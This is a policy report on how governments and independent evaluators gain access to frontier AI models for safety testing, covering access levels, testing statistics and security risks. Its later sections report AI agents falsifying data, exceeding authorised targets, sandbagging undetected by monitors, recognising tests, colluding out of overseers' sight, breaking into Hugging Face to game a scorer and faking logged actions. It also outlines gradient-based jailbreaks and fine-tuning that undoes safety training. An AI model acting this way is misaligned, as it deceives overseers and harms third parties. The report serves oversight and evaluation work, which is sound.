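# Government access to frontier AI models for safety evaluation, and the powers of advisory bodies

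## Why governments need permission to test AI models

Public bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union and China all test the most capable AI models in some form, looking for dangerous abilities and weak protections against misuse. Private companies own these models, and until a company releases one, it runs only on computers the company controls. To find out whether an unreleased model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, a government therefore needs the company to give its testers access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

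In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Anyone without access to the model had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and by early June the White House had changed its position and backed some safety measures.

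### Models, safeguards and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the company's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful responses. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Most leading companies therefore keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so customers can send text and get text back without having a copy of the model. Some companies publish their weights instead, which allows anyone, including a government, to test the model without asking permission, but only after it is released.

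Companies add safeguards to limit misuse. They filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious use, and train the model to refuse certain requests.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, its safeguards or both. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of Britain's testing body, lists four things to test for: abilities that would help a criminal or a hostile state, harms to society such as manipulation, weaknesses in the safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. In a cyber evaluation, testers might have the model try to break into a practice network with known flaws and record how far it gets. The British government ruled out pass or fail marks from the start and conceded that an evaluation may not find the limits of what a model can do.

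Companies evaluate their own models too. But in 2023 the British government was concerned that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, with no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It wanted developers to stop "marking their own homework". Private auditors cannot do all the testing either, because a tester can only judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is a real step towards a weapon by knowing what the real steps are, and states keep much of that knowledge secret.

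### Why testing before release is different

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, draws a useful comparison with cars. The US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. It can easily get cars from dealers, but unreleased AI models aren't for sale, so governments need permission to test them.

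In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state programme to test AI models, with more than 80 scientists and the use of a $500 million computing partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme's researchers can study only what the companies disclose publicly. Having staff and computers does not give the state access to unreleased models.

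A tester who waits for a model's public release loses time and also gets a version with its safeguards on. If the tester asks it for help with a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards held on that occasion, but little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. Customers cannot buy versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, but for this reason companies often lend them to the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the centre.

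Testing a model before release also leaves more ways to respond to a bad result. The company can still add safeguards, limit which customers get access, or delay the release. After release, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though this causes some disruption for itself and its users. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

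### Three routes to access

A government can get access through an agreement, a law that requires it, or an existing legal power created for another purpose.

Britain and the United States rely mainly on agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release with the companies' consent. Its American counterpart, CAISI, works the same way, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing both before and after release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added another voluntary scheme. It applies to "covered frontier models", which are those the government finds have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it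 with other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

A company under a legal duty must comply or face the consequences. The EU AI Act empowers the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models, and China requires an assessment before public release. In the United States, federal proposals include a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence service, access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

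It is harder to tell what testing is allowed under powers meant for other purposes, because they seldom mention it. Export control is the clearest case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling the newest of these models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. Such an order does not in itself give government testers access to a model, but a company that needs a licence has a strong reason to hand over whatever the licensing office asks to see.

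The government's buying power can work in the same way, but more quietly. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the June scheme is "framed as voluntary" while the federal government is a significant customer of many of the companies concerned. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Whatever the reason for that label, a supplier that saw it used will probably hesitate to refuse a request from the same government.

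The routes can overlap. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply for national defence, to require AI companies to report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). This was a legal duty, but it rested on a law written for another purpose and covered reports rather than the models themselves. The duty did not last, as Trump abolished the Biden review 17 months before he signed his own order, according to a headline in PPC Land, a trade news site.

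### Advisory bodies, regulators and five questions

An advisory body is a public body that can test, report and recommend but cannot order a company to do anything. AISI is one. Its founding paper describes it as "not a regulator" and disclaims responsibility for release decisions, which techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, took to mean that they stay with the developers. A statutory regulator is a public body to which a law gives power to compel, forbid or penalise. The labels are a little crude, since a body may have one such power and lack the rest. It is more informative to ask the same five questions of each:

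1. Can it compel access to a model? Without this power a body tests only the models, and the versions of them, that companies choose to lend.
2. Can it compel information, such as a company's own test results or reports of accidents? This is a separate matter from access. From January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will oblige large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, but it will not open an unreleased model to the state's scientists.
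3. Can it publish what it finds? For a body that cannot give orders, publicity may be the only form of pressure available. AISI publishes selected portions of its results and holds back proprietary and security-sensitive material. The American centre, which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.
4. Can it stop or delay a release? Executive Order 14409 confers no such power. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations.
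5. Can it impose a penalty? If not, a company that breaks its word risks only embarrassment and the goodwill of officials. In November 2026 ten AI companies, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a "Paris call" in which they promised to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has yet explained how the signatories' promises will be enforced.

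The power to block a model's release can be separate from the ability to test it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could halt the distribution of a model but had no general right to test one. Its own testing centre was examining unreleased models with their safeguards off, but had no power to delay their release.

### The dispute over voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access point first to speed. CAISI renegotiated its older partnerships and added new ones without needing a vote in Congress, and by May 2026 its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill is before two House committees, and if it passed, the Commerce Department would still have to write the regulations. Agreements are also easier to change, which helps in a field where a test can go out of date within months. In a similar spirit, a White House spokeswoman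 quoted by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, defended the June order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

A related worry is that lawmakers will require the wrong things. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Voluntary testing can help governments gather evidence before making rules.

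An engineer can also admit doubts to an adviser that she would keep from an official who might fine her employer. A company can lend a model with its safeguards removed, expecting the results to help it fix something. The AI Security Institute describes its position this way, as "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. This account is plausible, and the loan of models without safeguards is decent evidence for it, but it comes from the testers, who have an interest in describing the relationship as a good one. NIST likewise credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" in its announcement but gives no example.

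The objection to voluntary access is that a company can refuse, narrow or withdraw it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to AISI. The decision may not have been Anthropic's. Bloomberg had reported that the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back until American officials had judged them secure. Washington reversed that policy in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has no major developer of its own, so it depended on the consent of both the companies and their home government. After the reversal, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country in this position must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test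 latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

Voluntary schemes also cover only those who agree to take part. Google and Meta have not signed the Paris call, and neither have the American and Chinese governments. A company with an alarming model and a rival close behind has more reason than most to decline a test, so cooperation may fail when a government most wants it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell what participants have agreed to. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished its framework in August 2026 without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a starting date.

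Gottheimer argues that national security oversight cannot depend on such terms, and that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to fill the gap. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it uses a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical fact. On this evidence, the company objects to the improvised use of other powers.

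Even with a legal right of access, a government would need enough staff and time to test the models. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would let a developer go ahead if the government failed to finish its review in time. An understaffed agency with a legal right to test might therefore learn less than a well-staffed one that needs the developer's permission. Britain could presumably bar an untested model from its own market, but it would struggle to make an American company hand over a model that the company does not yet sell there. The fate of the 2024 reporting rule also suggests that a duty a president creates by order can be undone about as easily as an agreement.

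Much of the disagreement is about how often companies or their governments refuse important tests, and whether companies are less open when testing is compulsory. Both can in principle be observed. The events of September 2026 are evidence that refusal is a real risk. There is much less evidence about how compulsion affects openness, because so few governments have tried it with frontier models.

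California's frontier AI law of 2025, Senate Bill 53, takes a middle course. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Ziosi's co-authors and others call this "trust but verify". Stronger recommendations from the state's advisers, which Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November 2026, would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

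## Forms of access and what each lets testers find

"Access" to a model, whether provided by an agreement or a law, can mean very different arrangements. One tester may type questions into the same website as any customer, while another works in the company's office and reads the records of the model's training. If the first tester finds no problems, that is much weaker evidence of safety than if the second finds none.

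Most of the terms for types of access come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. A tester with black-box access sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access lets the tester see and change all of the internals, including the weights. The paper also introduced "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the model, such as its training data, its documentation and the company's own test results.

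Casper and colleagues argued that a black-box tester can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. They concluded that auditors should have deeper access when the stakes call for more scrutiny, and that readers cannot interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

This paper is an early statement of the case, and its description of current practice is out of date, since companies now show some testers their models' reasoning and details of their safeguards. Its evidence is also indirect, because it reviews earlier research, much of it on image classifiers and models with published weights, and does not compare auditors who had different access to the same private model. Such a comparison was still not possible two years later, since no outside evaluator had yet tried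 white-box access on a private model, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### The public interface

A tester who uses the public website, or the programming interface that companies sell to software developers, gets the same product as a customer, including its safeguards. This is enough to check whether known jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a refusal, still work. Testers learn little about the model's underlying abilities this way, and Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave them with too few results for sound statistics.

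*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box testing. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system being audited, and that the method works whatever the model's internal design. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is hard to accept now that models often recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

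### Safeguards-off access

A company can give testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or it can switch off the filters on inputs and outputs. Testers still have only black-box access, but refusals no longer block their tests. If a helpful-only model gives the wrong steps for making a toxin, the error is some evidence about its capabilities.

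Testers can also switch each protection on and off separately to find out which one stops an attack. A tester who sees only a blocked request cannot tell whether the model or a filter blocked it, so they cannot judge how much protection would remain if either failed. If the company also shares checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, testers can see roughly when an ability appeared.

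The tester may still fail to draw out an ability that the model has. A model might fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it poor tools and a confusing prompt. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box results depend heavily on how well the tester does it.

### Time, quotas and rare failures

A model can respond differently to the same task, so testers have to repeat their tests. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs, a tester who does 10 independent runs has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing the behaviour. With 60 runs, that chance falls to about 5% (0.95^60).

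A tester who has seen no dangerous event in n runs can also calculate a 95% upper bound on the true rate, p. The bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is p ≈ 3/n for large n. It is therefore about 5% after 60 clean runs and about 1% after 300. Even a 1% rate would be high for a model that handles millions of requests a day.

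Failures in real tests can be much rarer than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released that September with the company's most capable public model, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a tester with 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Apollo saw no falsification in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 0.015%.

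Apollo could do this because OpenAI gave it a high quota. Suppose instead that each run takes four hours and the company allows five at once. In three days, the length of Apollo's whole testing period for Astra, testers could complete 90 runs of a single scenario. Even if all 90 were clean, the true rate could still be about 3%. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They say that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

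The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble the conditions people care about. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalise from a test beyond its specific settings. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time. But in a different simulation that AISI designed, in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. All of these results can be correct, which is a good reason to let outsiders design their own tests instead of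 rerunning the company's.

### Written reasoning and output probabilities

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Companies often show customers only a summary of it. A tester who can read the original has a better chance of telling whether a model could not do a task, declined to do it, or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

In AISI's simulation, the chain of thought showed that Astra often considered the limits of its assignment and then exceeded them. Sometimes it asked the user for permission, received only an automated reply, and continued, even in some cases where its reasoning identified the reply as automated. A tester who saw only the actions might have concluded that the model had misunderstood its instructions.

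Testers cannot make some comparisons without access to a model's chain of thought. Apollo wanted to measure how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol was the obvious comparison, but Apollo had no access to its reasoning and had to use the older GPT-5.5.

Access to output probabilities can let testers detect rare responses without many repeated runs. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An ordinary user sees only the piece that the system picks. A tester who can see the probabilities might find that a model that refused 50 times in a row still had a 1% chance of beginning its reply with "Sure". This form of access is especially useful when time is short. It helps less with tasks that take a model hundreds of steps, because the probability of the whole sequence is much harder to work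 out.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on examples the tester chooses. It can show whether the company's safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to use it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models.

Fine-tuning access is most relevant to models that other people will be able to train, either because the company publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. It also gives a better estimate of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Even for a model that stays on the company's servers, fine-tuning can draw out abilities that prompts miss. Charnock and colleagues say OpenAI has given outsiders this access in the past.

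Fine-tuning is easy to get wrong. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings. An outside tester without the developer's code may fine-tune a model badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

### White-box access

A tester with white-box access can see the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and its gradients, which show how a small change in any of those numbers would affect the output. Gradients make it much easier to search for jailbreaks. While a black-box tester has to try many phrasings and see what works, a white-box tester can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, make them and repeat. The resulting prompts can look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

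Casper and colleagues point out that researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on models with published weights, then tried them on the private models. This is good evidence that white-box methods are powerful, but it also means that outsiders can get some of the benefit without access to the private model.

Testers can also change the model's activations directly. This may set off a harmful behaviour even when nobody has found the input that normally triggers it, such as the secret phrase for a hidden backdoor.

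Other white-box methods look for what a model represents internally. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, she can look for signs of pandering across many conversations. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics, but it is not proof, because the information may be there in a form the classifier misses. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but she still has to find out whether the model uses it.

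Testers can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights, either by working on the company's premises or by sending instructions through an interface that runs them on the company's servers. These arrangements carry security risks of their own. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the risks for each kind of access.

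### Documents on training and safeguards

A tester who knows what went into the training data can guess what dangerous knowledge the model may have picked up, and one who has read the results of the company's own tests can avoid repeating those tests. Even a basic document like the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, may show that the model avoided a question because of those instructions and not because it lacked the knowledge.

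Testers can attack safeguards more precisely when they have information about them. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic told AISI and CAISI how their safeguards worked, what scores their filters produced and what weaknesses were known, and that this helped the testers find more flaws. Without such details, testers spend much of their time working out what safeguards they are attacking.

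Documents can also help explain why something went wrong, which is difficult to learn from the model alone. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material others had overlooked. Internal reports can show whether a company knew about a problem and what it did next. An easier option is for the company to confirm something without handing over the evidence. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to trust that statement.

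### Proposals for standard levels of access

By 2025, standards for outside evaluation had begun to mention access without clearly defining it. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, and the AEF-1 standard calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation covers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each adding to the one before.

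| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with safeguards-off versions, checkpoints and chain of thought | Topics in the training data, system prompt, main safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and filter responses | Adds detailed test methods and technical settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
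| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to filters | Adds training-data breakdown and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, when release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is already feasible for frontier companies. They also match the levels to three phrases in the European code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. The levels are probably more useful for describing an evaluation than for setting what every evaluation needs. If a company offers AL2 access for only a week, for example, the time limit may matter more than the access level. One kind of access also does not fully replace another. Charnock and colleagues say that some backdoors would be very hard to find with black-box access, even if the tester had the entire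 training dataset.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Apollo raised this concern in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception.

Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure rose to 50.6%. These figures count only what the model wrote down, so the true rate could be higher. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. More runs would not solve this, because even 20,000 runs without misbehaviour in a test that the model recognises only show how it behaves in that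 test.

Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and in some runs it attacked anyway. AISI could not tell how far this suspicion affected the model's actions. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified the targets as fake. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before they went beyond their task.

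A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is becoming less reliable as evidence for testers. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described it as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it wrote there. In one test, models had to follow odd rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the models' reasoning was about equally long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it.

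OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. Astra was also somewhat easier to monitor from its actions alone than its predecessor was. Even so, the company concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

This strengthens the case for white-box access, since a tester can examine activations whether or not the model writes its reasoning down. It is uncertain how well this would work on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on models with published weights in which activations helped to reveal sandbagging, but OpenAI says it is still investigating such methods.

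### Logs of use inside the company

Testers can also look at how a model behaves on real work. Companies use their own models heavily, often before release, and keep logs of what the models do. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its internal records and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of each. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was more realistic than most, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. An outsider could not have built this test without the company's logs.

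An investigation of a real attack best illustrates what records can reveal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate.

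OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but the records showed that about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could have detected an intrusion but not this motive. METR could not test the main model involved afterwards either, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

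Who chose the records also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, and METR substantially revised its report as a result. In about 7% of the larger set, agents had faked some of their own recorded actions, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes, some of which METR did not catch for some time.

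OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, though METR thinks a full investigation should cover such matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to investigate whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, work that could take weeks or months.

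OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said it had lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data, though METR's work still depended on OpenAI's agreement.

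### Evaluators placed inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, and can investigate a strange test result by examining the training data and questioning the engineer who chose it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord in which they said they would work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

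Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closer of the two to the original pledge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of the model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

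Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is more questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company and should not, for example, receive funding from it. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. UA.News reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

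In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to talk.

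On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of assessments. The evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff, but only as far as each assessment requires. Goodfire will study the models' internals, so outside evaluators are starting to use the white-box methods that Charnock and colleagues could not find in use on private models in January. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access limited to each assessment falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The published terms seem to support this criticism.

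Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how the limits work in practice. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether the company's models could secretly work against it and whether anyone would notice, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

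## Risks created by giving testers access

Giving testers more access can make a test more informative, but it also gives outsiders more to steal or leak, and the test itself can cause harm. Companies have five main reasons for limiting access: someone could steal the model's weights, trade secrets could leak, dangerous outputs could spread, injured parties could sue, and testing could delay a release.

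Only the risks of model theft and exposed trade secrets clearly grow with the depth of access. A tester who can only query a model cannot copy it, but could train an imitation on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the ordinary programming interface. A tester who can read the weights can take an exact copy. A tester who reads about a company's training methods also learns far more of its trade secrets than one who sees only outputs.

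The danger from outputs depends more on whether the safeguards are on than on how deep the tester's access is. A tester with black-box access to a helpful-only model can get the same instructions for a toxin as one who holds the weights, and can leak them just as easily. Legal liability depends largely on what the model can reach during the test, such as the open internet. Deeper tests take longer, but evaluators who work inside a company during development can complete much of the testing before the release date.

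Public evidence of thefts or leaks through evaluators is thin. The closest case in Hurel and colleagues is from February 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the full model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of their other examples, such as a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, did not involve evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. These cases justify security requirements for evaluators but are weak grounds for refusing access altogether.

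### The RUSI Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on the risks of outside evaluation, how those risks vary with the type of access, and how to reduce them. Thirty-nine experts contributed through the workshops or individual consultations, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier companies. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

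The main result is a matrix that pairs types of access with types of risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "low" means that it contributes only slightly or indirectly. In the table below, "rebuilding" means learning enough about a company's methods to make a similar model, and "tampering" means altering the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor. A dash marks a pair that has no rating.

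| Access to | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Misuse | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals (change) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
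| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and network connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that access that lets testers change a model's internals is the most dangerous type, but that every type carries some risk. They rate the risk of jailbreaks as high even for query access, because a jailbreak needs only a prompt. Stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after a test make the other risks worse, so Hurel and colleagues want strict login controls for every test.

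The ratings, which the paper describes as indicative, draw on published research, reported incidents and the experts' judgement. The row for tools and network connections is the least convincing, as it has no rating for misuse or accidental exposure. One reason for this gap is that the paper covers only harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, and not harm from a model that misbehaves on its own. AISI's tests two months after publication showed that this was a significant omission.

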